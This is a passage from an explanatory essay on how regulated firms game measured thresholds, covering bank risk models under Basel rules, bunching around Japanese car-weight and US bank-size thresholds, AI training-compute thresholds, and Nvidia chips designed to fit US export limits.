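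From 2008 to 2012, the average estimated default probability was 1.8 percent for loans under the model-based approach and 2.6 percent for the others. But the model-based loans actually defaulted more often, at 2.1 to 3.0 percent a year, compared with 1.9 to 2.6 percent for the rest. Estimates for the model-based loans were too low in every year, through both the recession and the recovery. For the other loans, estimates matched defaults closely in 2008 and were slightly too high afterward. A general failure to foresee the financial crisis would have affected both groups.

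The two groups might still have contained different kinds of borrower, so the study compared two banks' estimates for the same company in the same year. A company that defaults normally does so on all its loans, so both banks were estimating the same number. The estimate was 22 to 29 percent lower at the bank whose capital requirement depended on it. Banks had generally moved the portfolios with the best models to model-based capital requirements first, so the lower estimates should have been the more accurate ones.

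The error was also largest where it saved the most capital. The table divides the model-based loans into four groups with the same number of loans in each and shows the capital required per €100 of unsecured lending.

| Estimated default probability | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital required, from estimates | Capital required, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
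| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have had to hold €34.7 billion more capital against these loans, an increase of 76 percent. The safest-looking group accounted for €24.4 billion of that. Sorting loans by their estimates exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because many of the lowest estimates will be too low by chance. Chance errors would also make the highest estimates too high on average, but those were too low as well.

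It is less clear how the estimates came to be low. The problem was concentrated in new lending. Banks did not cut the estimate for an existing loan when it moved to the new approach, a change supervisors would have noticed. By 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Loans outside the model-based approach showed no such difference. Behn and colleagues suggest that loan officers may have stopped recording unfavorable impressions of a borrower, since these now raised the bank's capital requirement.

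They also consider an innocent explanation, the winner's curse. Suppose a company's true default probability is 2 percent and three banks honestly estimate it at 1, 2 and 3 percent. Under Basel II, the bank with the 1 percent estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan and win the customer. The loan register then contains only the 1 percent estimate. Each bank's model is right on average over all the companies it rates, but underestimates the risk of those that borrow from that bank. This is a pure case of the Lucas critique, because the relation between estimated and actual default rates fails without anybody cheating.

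The interest rates are evidence against honest error as a full explanation. Banks charged an average of 8.8 percent on the model-based loans and 7.9 percent on the others, and the difference remained when the study compared loans to the same company in the same year. Banks that believed these borrowers were safer would have had little reason to charge them more. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on defaults, because the study inferred the rates from repayment records and could do so for only about 12,000 yearly observations of loans. The banks had too little capital whether or not the error was deliberate, so the distinction does not matter for their stability.

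### Trading losses at large banks

VaR is easier to check than a default probability, because each day's loss either exceeds it or does not. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly reports from large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada for 2002 to 2013. They counted exceptions, the days on which a bank lost more than its VaR. A correct 99 percent VaR should produce 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days. Banks overstated their risk before the financial crisis, when they averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter, and after it, when they averaged 0.15, but understated it in 2007 to 2009, when they averaged 1.52. Because these errors offset each other, the average for the whole period was 0.54, close to the expected number.

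Some of that is the ordinary failure of models fitted to calm data. To separate it from the effect of incentives, Begley and colleagues tested whether a bank had more exceptions after its capital fell, controlling for differences between banks and for shocks common to all of them in a quarter. A bank short of capital gains more from a low VaR because raising money from shareholders is then expensive. When capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions during it, about twice the average number. The VaR of banks with little capital also responded less to recent market volatility, which suggests they used their freedom to choose volatility assumptions.

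Lending shows the same tendency. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) compared banks that had made the same loans together and found that those with less capital reported lower risk.

### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan's experience in 2012 shows how a new model can bring a bank back under its risk limit. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, had a large and growing portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. In January 2012 these trades pushed the whole bank above its internal VaR limit for several days. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in a 2013 report that the bank then adopted a new VaR model for the office, which cut the office's VaR by about half and ended the breach. The traders went on to increase their positions, and the portfolio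 lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

JPMorgan first reported an average VaR of $67 million for the office in the first quarter of 2012. In May it withdrew the new model. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports that the bank restated the figure as $129 million using the old method. According to the Subcommittee, staff had to enter data into the new model by hand, and its formulas contained errors.

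The bank had set this limit itself, although managers had also told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total on which required capital depends. The errors do not prove intent, but the office had every reason to welcome a model that halved its VaR, and a mistake that doubled it would probably have been noticed much sooner.

### What cruder rules invited

Daníelsson concluded that crude capital ratios might be the only workable rule for the time being. But banks had also responded to Basel I, which was a crude rule. It required the same capital for a loan to a solid company at 3 percent interest as for a loan to a shaky one at 8 percent, so a bank could raise its return by choosing the riskier borrower. Supervisors introduced model-based weights largely to remove this incentive.

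Fixed weights can also change the risk of the assets they apply to. Behn and colleagues cite the economist Viral Acharya, who argued that low risk weights led banks to buy large amounts of securities backed by home mortgages. In his account, this buying turned an asset class that had seemed safe into a danger to the whole system. The weights might have been accurate when regulators chose them.

Internal models did some of what supervisors wanted. In the German data, the models that determined capital were slightly better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. The banks that used them increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to other banks, and by more to companies with low estimated risk. Daníelsson's corollary is too strong for these models, because their ranking of borrowers remained informative under regulation. However, the level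 of their risk estimates became unreliable, and required capital depends on that level. A supervisor could in principle keep the ranking and correct the level using observed defaults.

That correction would be slow because defaults are rare, supervisors examined hundreds of models one at a time, and they did not see the interest rates that revealed what the German banks were doing. Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would still shift their lending toward loans with low capital requirements under those models.

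### Backtesting and the output floor

Backtesting compares a model's past predictions with what happened. For trading risk, the Basel rules count a bank's exceptions over the past year. A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone and multiplies its VaR by 3. With five to nine it is in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rises in steps, and with ten or more it is in the red zone, where the multiplier is 4.

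If returns follow a normal distribution, a bank that reports its VaR honestly expects 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days and has about a one-in-nine chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck. If it reports 10 percent too little, it expects 4.5 exceptions and still has a slightly better than even chance of avoiding a penalty. If it reports 25 percent too little, it expects about ten, and the multiplier of 4 raises its capital requirement to what it would have been with an honest report (4 × 0.75 = 3). The multiplier cannot fully offset larger understatements. A bank that reported half its true VaR would certainly end up in the red zone, but would need only two-thirds of the capital required under an honest report (4 × 0.5 = 2). Only the supervisor's power to intervene or reject the model would then deter the bank from underreporting.

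The penalty also comes late, so a bank in trouble can report a low VaR now and face the higher multiplier a year later, when it may have recovered. A bank that has already left the green zone also has less to lose from further exceptions. Begley and colleagues found that banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just inside the green zone. They attribute this to incentives, on the reasonable assumption that model quality does not change abruptly between four exceptions and five.

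The output floor, part of the final Basel III standard of 2017, limits how much a bank can gain from using its own models. The bank's total risk-weighted assets may not be less than 72.5 percent of the total under the standard weights. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, and at 8 percent its required capital rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. The floor applies without anyone having to prove that a model is wrong. But a bank whose models give €90 billion can still gain by lowering its estimates until it reaches the floor. Once there, its required capital depends only on the standard weights, so it again has an incentive to pick the riskiest borrower in each class.

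*Rational blinders* is a theoretical analysis in which a bank knows better than its regulator which risk models are correct. Raising capital requirements without checking the models makes an optimistic model more valuable to the bank, so more banks may adopt one and take greater risks.

Countries have adopted the floor at different speeds. The European Union's 2024 law raises it in steps from 50 percent in 2025 to 72.5 percent in 2030, with concessions for some loans until the end of 2032. The UK rules start in January 2027 and the floor reaches its full level in 2030, under the timetable the Bank of England announced in January 2025. The United States already had a stricter version. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its largest banks have had to meet the capital requirement calculated with standard weights as well as the one calculated with their own models.

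US regulators proposed their version of the final Basel III rules in 2023. They rescinded it in March 2026 when they issued a new package, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new package set no deadline for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). The Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize the rules on December 1, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

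## Car weight classes and bank size limits: measuring the response to a line

German banks made some default estimates that counted toward their capital requirements and some that did not, so economists could isolate the effect of the rule. Such comparisons are rare, but when a rule begins at a published threshold, economists can often measure the response by counting the cases just on the favorable side. They developed this method, called bunching, to study income taxes, and *Bunching* (Kleven 2016) describes its spread to many other fields.

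The method applies to notches, which are jumps, and also to kinks, which are changes in slope. If the tax rate rises from 20 to 30 percent on income above $50,000, the first dollar above that point is taxed only ten cents more than the dollar before it.

### The method in a small example

Suppose a law requires companies with 50 or more employees to appoint a safety officer, and an analyst wants to know how much this costs them. The numbers in this example are invented.

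| Employees | Companies observed | Companies expected without the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–39 | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| 40–44 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 45–49 | 170 | 110 | +60 |
| 50–54 | 40 | 100 | −60 |
| 55–59 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 60–64 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The analyst groups the companies by size and fits a straight line through the counts, leaving out the two groups next to the threshold. The counts fall by ten per group, so without the law there should be 110 companies with 45 to 49 employees and 100 with 50 to 54. There are 60 more than expected below the threshold and 60 fewer above it. Because the excess matches the shortfall, companies probably stayed small to avoid the law. A shortfall larger than the excess would suggest that some had closed or moved away.

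To turn this into a cost, the analyst notes that 100 companies spread evenly over five sizes means 20 at each. If those nearest the threshold moved first, the 60 that moved would otherwise have had 50, 51 or 52 employees. If each extra employee adds $4,000 a year to profit, a company that would have had 52 employees gave up $12,000 a year to stay at 49, while one that would have had 53 was unwilling to give up $16,000. Complying with the law must therefore cost between $12,000 and $16,000 a year.

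### Japanese cars

Japan has set fuel-economy standards by vehicle weight since 1979. The targets get easier in steps as weight increases. Under the older of two recent standards, the target was 13 kilometers per liter for a car just below 1,520 kilograms and 10.5 for a car at 1,520. Each manufacturer had to meet the average target of the cars it sold, so adding ten kilograms to a 1,510-kilogram car made compliance easier for the manufacturer's whole fleet.

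The government had fitted its schedule to the relation between weight and fuel economy among existing cars. That method gives the best schedule only if manufacturers do not change the weight of their cars in response. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) tested whether they did, using government data on every new car model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,100 to 1,700 versions a year.

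They sorted the cars into groups 10 kilograms wide and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the groups at the thresholds. This curve was slightly too low, because the cars that moved to a threshold were missing from the weights below it. They therefore raised the curve over those weights until its total matched the actual number of cars. At 1,520 kilograms, the data for 2001 to 2008 had about 390 versions, while the curve predicted about 104. At 2,020 kilograms, there were 8.5 times as many as predicted.

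Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made about 10 percent of cars heavier because of the rule, by 110 kilograms on average. The estimate is conservative because they assumed that no car moved up more than one weight class.

The average weight of the models on sale also rose, from 1,241 kilograms in 2001 to 1,477 in 2013. This rise alone is weak evidence of a response to the rule, since buyers may have wanted larger cars. The cluster of cars at exactly 1,520 kilograms is stronger evidence, because a change in taste would not produce it. In 2009 the government introduced a new standard with narrower steps at different weights, and the peaks moved to the new thresholds.

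The added weight is a form of gaming because it earned the manufacturer an easier target while working against the purpose of the rule. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other cars. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate that an extra 110 kilograms raises the chance that a car is involved in a death during its lifetime by about 0.02 percentage points. At $9.3 million per life, the added risk costs about $2,000 per car, or $1 billion a year for the half million cars affected.

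Japan had a reason to take weight into account. A single target for all cars is much harder for heavy ones to meet, and it cost more than the weight-based rule in Ito and Sallee's simulations. The cheapest option was a single target with tradable credits, which let a manufacturer that beats the target sell its surplus to one that misses it. The weight-based rule cost twice as much, according to *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018).

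### American banks at $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US banking law passed after the financial crisis, sets thresholds by a bank's total assets. Above $10 billion, a bank must run annual stress tests, accept a cap on the fees it charges merchants for debit card payments, report to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and set up a risk committee. Further rules begin at $50 billion.

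Before the law, there were slightly more banks with $10 to $11 billion in assets than with $9 to $10 billion. Afterward there were fewer than half as many. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, used this change to estimate what the rules cost. They looked for the marginal bank, the one that would be equally well off shrinking to $10 billion or growing to its preferred size and complying. If that preferred size is A billion dollars, then in their model

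cost of the rules, as a share of profit = 1 − (1 + g) × e^(−g), where g = ln(A/10).

They estimate A at $10.97 billion, which makes g about 0.093 and the cost about 0.41 percent of yearly profit. The cost is low because a bank loses little profit by shrinking slightly. The marginal bank gives up 8.9 percent of its assets, but it can drop its most expensive funding, so it earns 9.3 percent more on each remaining dollar. Its profit is then 0.911 × 1.093, or 99.6 percent of what it would have been. A rule can therefore cause visible bunching even if it costs banks little.

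Banks in the sample earned about 1.6 percent of their assets a year, so the rules that begin at $10 billion cost a bank of that size roughly $650,000 a year. The rules that begin at $50 billion add a cost of 0.11 percent of profit, so a bank of that size pays about $4.2 million a year for both sets of rules, enough to employ 52 compliance officers.

Surveys and estimates from other organizations had put the cost of Dodd-Frank at 0.9 to 9.9 percent of profit, but banks hoping for lighter rules have a reason to exaggerate. Alvero and colleagues also compared the accounts of banks above and below $10 billion and found almost no difference in administrative spending. This comparison leaves out costs that are not recorded as expenses, such as the cost of holding more capital, and the banks the rules would have burdened most may have stayed below the threshold.

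Several checks suggest that the banks were responding to the law. Banks did not bunch at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no rules begin, or at $10 billion before 2010. The bunching shrank after Congress relaxed many of the rules in 2018.

Other rules appear to cost far more. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) applied a similar method to US disclosure and governance rules that begin when the value of a company's publicly traded shares passes a threshold. It estimated the total cost at 4.1 percent of market value for the median listed company.

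### Why bunching alone cannot give the size of a response

In the invented example, the 60 extra companies are the product of two unknown numbers: how many companies would have been at each size just above the threshold, and how many sizes they moved from. The analyst took the first number, 20, from the straight line, but nobody can observe the true number. If 30 companies would have had 50 employees and another 30 would have had 51, those two sizes account for all 60, and the law costs $8,000 to $12,000. If 15 companies would have been at each size, they moved from four sizes, and the law costs $16,000 to $20,000.

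Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this objection in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*. Economists had used bunching at tax thresholds to estimate this elasticity, which is the percentage by which people's taxable income rises when they keep 1 percent more of each extra dollar. The paper showed that for any elasticity above zero, some distribution of preferences reproduces the observed incomes exactly. In one example, elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 all produce the same incomes around a tax threshold at $20,000.

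Bunching at a kink still shows that people respond, provided their preferences vary smoothly. At a notch, a gap on the unfavorable side could also show how far people moved, but only if the analyst uses the right formula for their preferences. There is no clean gap in the data for either the Japanese cars or the American banks.

To estimate the size of a response, an analyst has to assume something about the missing distribution. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, offer ways to check how much the estimate depends on that assumption. When they applied these methods to a US tax credit for low earners, the estimate for unmarried self-employed people was robust to different assumptions, but the estimate for married self-employed people was not. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) describes another option, which is to use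 the distribution from a time or place without the threshold. Alvero and colleagues had such data from before Dodd-Frank. They assumed that the number of banks falls with size according to a power law, which fitted the earlier data well. A different curve gave similar cost estimates.

### Paper responses and small samples

A real change and a change in reporting can look the same in a histogram. Anyone can check a car's weight on a scale, but a bank's size depends on when someone measures it. The cap on debit card fees uses assets at the end of the calendar year, whereas the stress-test rule uses the average over four quarters. A bank that sold securities in December and bought them back in January could escape the cap without being any smaller for the rest of the year. In South African tax records, Ramadorai and Anagol found that small businesses with paid tax advisers were not much more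 sensitive to the tax rate but bunched more sharply, mainly because they could adjust their taxable income more easily.

Companies can also avoid a rule without changing the regulated quantity. The US Clean Air Act restricts businesses in polluted counties but exempts small businesses. Ito and Sallee cite a study that found no sign of firms staying small to qualify. It found that firms instead set up in counties where the restrictions did not apply. A bunching test would miss this response.

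The method also needs many cases close to the threshold. Ito and Sallee estimated an excess of 5 cars at 980 kilograms, the lightest threshold in Japan's new standard for ordinary cars, but the standard error was 6, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The bank study had about 40,000 quarterly observations over 19 years, but they covered only some 530 banks at a time, of which about 40 had assets between $10 billion and $50 billion.

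### What a test on AI training runs would need

A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that apply the bunching method to AI training runs. Doing so would require reliable compute figures for individual AI models, which many developers do not publish. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates some figures from benchmark scores or, for image and video generators, from users' preferences. Such estimates could hide developers' response to a threshold. If a developer trains with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and uses better methods to match a system trained with 2 × 10^25, an estimate based on benchmark scores will wrongly put the new system above a threshold of 10^25.

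A developer's own compute estimate also depends on assumptions. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a family of language models, estimates compute for the EU's AI Act by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually in use. Using a separate share for each stage of training, based on measurements from a smaller model, gave a total of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the large model, about 2.2 times the total from assuming 30 percent throughout.

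The difference did not matter for a system so far below 10^25. Near the threshold, an error of that size could turn a true figure of 9 × 10^24 into an estimate anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25, which could spread out any bunching. The Japanese car weights were accurate to 10 kilograms, less than 1 percent of a typical car's weight. If the rules let developers choose the assumption, those near the threshold could also get below it by choosing the one that gives the lower figure, which would produce bunching without any change in training.

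The small number of known AI models near a threshold is another obstacle. Epoch AI counts only publicly announced, notable models whose compute it can estimate, and the true number of published models at 10^23 FLOP could easily be four times higher than its count. There are fewer models at 10^25 FLOP. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months.

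Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers would have trained ten AI models just below a threshold and ten just above it, but they shrink three of the larger training runs to get below it. The analyst sees 13 models below and 7 above. If nobody had responded to the threshold, 13 or more of the 20 would fall below it by chance about 13 percent of the time. With 100 models and the same rate of avoidance, the split would be 65 to 35, which would happen by chance less than once in 500 tries.

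Collecting data for longer helps less with training runs than it did with cars, because the distribution expected without a rule changes much faster while the analyst waits for more cases. The average weight of Japanese car models rose by about 1.5 percent a year, whereas the largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, or 12 percent a month.

The analyst also needs data from before developers expected a rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* dates the US order that required developers to report large training runs to October 2023, and the EU threshold is from the same year. Few training runs before then came near 10^25 FLOP, let alone the 10^26 in the US order. Ending the earlier period when obligations took effect would give more data but could miss early responses, like those of Japanese manufacturers that adjusted their cars before the year they had to comply.

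Removing a threshold can be as informative as introducing one, as banks' behavior after 2018 showed. *Beyond Training* lists the US order as revoked, but the revocation is a poor test because the order only required reports and California has since adopted a threshold at the same value. Better data would have to come from regulators, but a regulator that collects compute figures only from developers above its threshold will have no record of the AI models just below it.

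## US export limits on AI chips and the chips designed to fit them

Chip makers publish the figures used in export rules, so anyone can check how close a product is to a legal limit. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of AI chips above stated performance levels. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, has since designed six products that fall just outside the restrictions. Six products are far too few for the bunching method, but Nvidia's purpose is clear. In February 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company would compete in China "within the specifications of U.S. restrictions" (Fortune, 2024).

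### The 2022 rule and the interconnect limit

Training a large AI model takes hundreds or thousands of chips that work on the same calculation and constantly exchange results. A chip's usefulness for training therefore depends on its processing speed and its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted chips that reached limits on both. The interconnect limit was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The processing limit was 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by their bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on.

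These limits matched Nvidia's A100, which was already on the market. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by the bit length gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and the chip's interconnect runs at exactly 600 GB/s. An exporter needed a license to sell such a chip to China, and the Bureau would normally refuse to grant one.

By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its interconnect slowed to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it added the H800, a similarly slowed version of its newer H100. The H800's processing score of 989 × 16 = 15,824 was more than three times the limit, but the chip was legal because Nvidia had cut its interconnect from 900 to 400 GB/s. The rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s, so the reduction had to be permanent.

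The A800 is close to pure threshold gaming, since it kept all of the A100's processing speed. The H800 gave up more than half of the H100's interconnect speed, which makes training harder, but DeepSeek later showed that it was still quite feasible. A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that chips outside the limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability."

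### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the interconnect limit, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, identified as the one Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips around. The A800 and H800 then needed licenses on their processing speed alone. The Bureau kept the figure of 4,800 and named the measure total processing performance (TPP):

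TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length.

Exporters had complained that the 2022 text allowed several ways to do this calculation. That text used the longest bit length of any input or output. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits, so a literal reading would have doubled the A100's score to 9,984. The new definition uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. It also excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which a chip skips zeros.

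A buyer can get around a per-chip limit by using two chips with a TPP of 4,700 instead of one with 9,400. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. A 300-square-millimeter chip with a TPP of 2,000 is well under the 4,800 limit but has a performance density of 6.7. A buyer could put many of these chips in a data center and get as much processing from the same amount of silicon as with restricted chips.

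The strictest controls applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second tier covered less powerful chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could sell second-tier chips to China if they notified the Bureau first and it did not object within 25 days. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800, whatever their density.

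Nvidia soon had four new products for China. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* lists the H20, L20 and L2, all for data centers. The fourth product, the RTX 4090D, is a graphics card for gamers. The ordinary RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, which is above the export limit, so Nvidia disabled 11 percent of the processing units to make the 4090D. The table uses Nvidia's specifications but leaves out the speeds it lists for sparse calculations.

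| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) × bits | TPP | Density | Limit it stayed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 6.0 | none |
| RTX 4090D | 588.5 × 8 | 4,708 | 7.7 | TPP of 4,800 |
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 and density of 3.2 |
| L20 | 239 × 8 | 1,912 | 3.1 | density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 193 × 8 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

All four new chips have a TPP or a density within 4 percent of a limit. The H20's TPP is far below the 4,800 limit but just under 2,400, where the second tier starts.

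A manufacturer can also lower a chip's density by making the chip larger. The H20 has the same 814 square millimeters of silicon as the H100, but most of its processing capacity is unavailable. A chip with the same TPP and less than 740 square millimeters of silicon would have had a density above 3.2. The density limit rewarded Nvidia for using more silicon than the chip needed, much as Japan's fuel-economy rule rewarded heavier cars.

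### Memory bandwidth and the H20

The 2023 limits did much of what the Bureau wanted for training. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's processing speed, so a training run limited by processing speed would need almost seven times as many H20s as H100s. But the Bureau now had no limit on interconnect speed or on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads from its own memory. Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 GB/s interconnect and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the H100.

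Memory bandwidth matters most for inference. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read those parameters 57 times a second and the H100 48 times, which limits how many tokens per second each can generate for a single user. The H20's slow processor hardly matters here, because the arithmetic for one token takes about half a millisecond, while reading the parameters takes 17.5 milliseconds.

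When a company serves many users, its chips read the parameters once and apply them to a whole batch of answers. In this example, the processor becomes the bottleneck at a batch of about 37 on the H20 and about 295 on the H100, so the H100 is almost seven times faster for very large batches. The H20 is slightly faster for small batches. It also has an advantage in long conversations, because the chip must reread stored information about the earlier text for every new token.

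Inference was already a large business when Nvidia launched the H20. Nvidia estimated in its *NVDA Q4 2024 Earnings Call* that inference accounted for about 40 percent of its data center revenue over the previous year. Inference's share of AI work grew as developers found that models could solve harder problems by computing for longer before they answered, the substitution that Ord's formula describes. That growth was technical drift and would have weakened TPP as a proxy even without the H20. The chip's extra memory bandwidth was a behavioral response, and the two changes reinforced each other.

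### Licensing decisions in 2025 and 2026

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing (2025), the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof." The 2023 rule had not limited either kind of bandwidth. Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge, and the restriction also covered AMD's comparable MI308 chip (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had "explicitly designed" the product line to comply with the earlier limits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025).

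In July the administration signaled that it might allow H20 sales after all, which Fortune (2025) describes as part of a trade truce with China. In January a rule in the Federal Register (2026) went much further. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. As in 2022, officials had fitted the limits to existing products. The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of 15,824, and AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 1,307 × 16 = 20,912, just under the new limit.

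This time, however, the rule makes it much harder for manufacturers to design new chips to fit its limits. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the Federal Register published the rule. Shipments to China may not exceed half of the quantity sold to American customers, so a chip made only for China could not be exported. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment, which guards against false specifications. These conditions address redesign more directly than changing the measure again would, but they will date quickly because no later chip can qualify until the Bureau amends the rule.

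### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in December 2024, is the best-known evidence of what a Chinese lab could do with the permitted chips. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, stated in its technical report that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier with broadly comparable test scores, took 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s, which have the same processing speed as H800s but a faster interconnect.

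DeepSeek adopted some of its methods in direct response to the interconnect limit. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the company avoided tensor parallelism in training because the H800's links were too slow for it. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the work of each layer of the model and exchange results after every step. DeepSeek's engineers also wrote their own communication software so that chips could calculate while data was in transit.

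DeepSeek-V3 also saves computation in ways that would have appealed to any developer. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it does much of its arithmetic in 8 bits instead of 16. The total of 2.788 million GPU hours reflects both these savings and the adaptations to the H800, and nobody has published a breakdown of their effects.

People who think the controls backfired see DeepSeek-V3 as a product of scarcity. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, loses sales under the controls, called them a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had spurred on Chinese developers and chip makers. His claim about chip makers has some support. Fortune cited reports that by early 2024 Chinese technology companies were losing interest in Nvidia's downgraded chips, which were now closer in performance to cheaper domestic ones.

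Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued the opposite in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so he has an interest too. He estimated that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year across the industry, and that DeepSeek-V3 was roughly on that trend, matching American models seven to ten months older. On this view, the controls had not yet had time to work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money.

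The timing supports Amodei's reading. H800 sales were legal until the autumn of 2023, so DeepSeek-V3 is evidence only about the 2022 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security had put that rule into effect almost immediately because notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile, but chips that met its interconnect limit stayed legal for about another year, so buyers could stockpile A800s and, from 2023, H800s. Such a stockpile loses value gradually. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a lab that has enough chips for the largest run today and adds none will have enough for only a sixteenth of the largest run in two years. Better algorithms help that lab, but its competitors can use most of them as well.

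Evidence from 2026 suggests that computing power is still scarce for Chinese labs. The strongest sign is that Chinese companies still seek restricted chips in data centers abroad, which the Bureau moved to limit in November 2026. A lab that had learned to do without advanced chips would have little reason to rent them. The best Chinese models also remain some months behind the leading American ones, but that fits either account. The efficiency gains are real, but they seem to have only partly made up for the missing hardware.

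### Smuggling, renting and the 2026 rule

Redesigning a chip to fit the limits is legal, and it changes how the measured quantity relates to what the chip can do. Smuggling, which is illegal, leaves that relation intact because a smuggled H100 still performs to its specifications. It makes the count of chips in China wrong, and the remedy is enforcement. A Chinese company that rents needs neither redesigned nor smuggled chips, because it uses chips in a third country over the internet.

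The Bureau of Industry and Security knew about renting by October 2023, when it cited credible reports that Chinese companies were using restricted chips in data centers abroad and asked cloud providers to comment on possible rules. Its main response came three years later. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's aim as preventing companies from circumventing the existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule also contains contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal, so which rentals violate the law is in dispute.

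Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule applies to data centers anywhere in the world, and it also covers companies headquartered in other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s or H200s. The 2,048 chips used to train DeepSeek-V3 total 32 million TPP.

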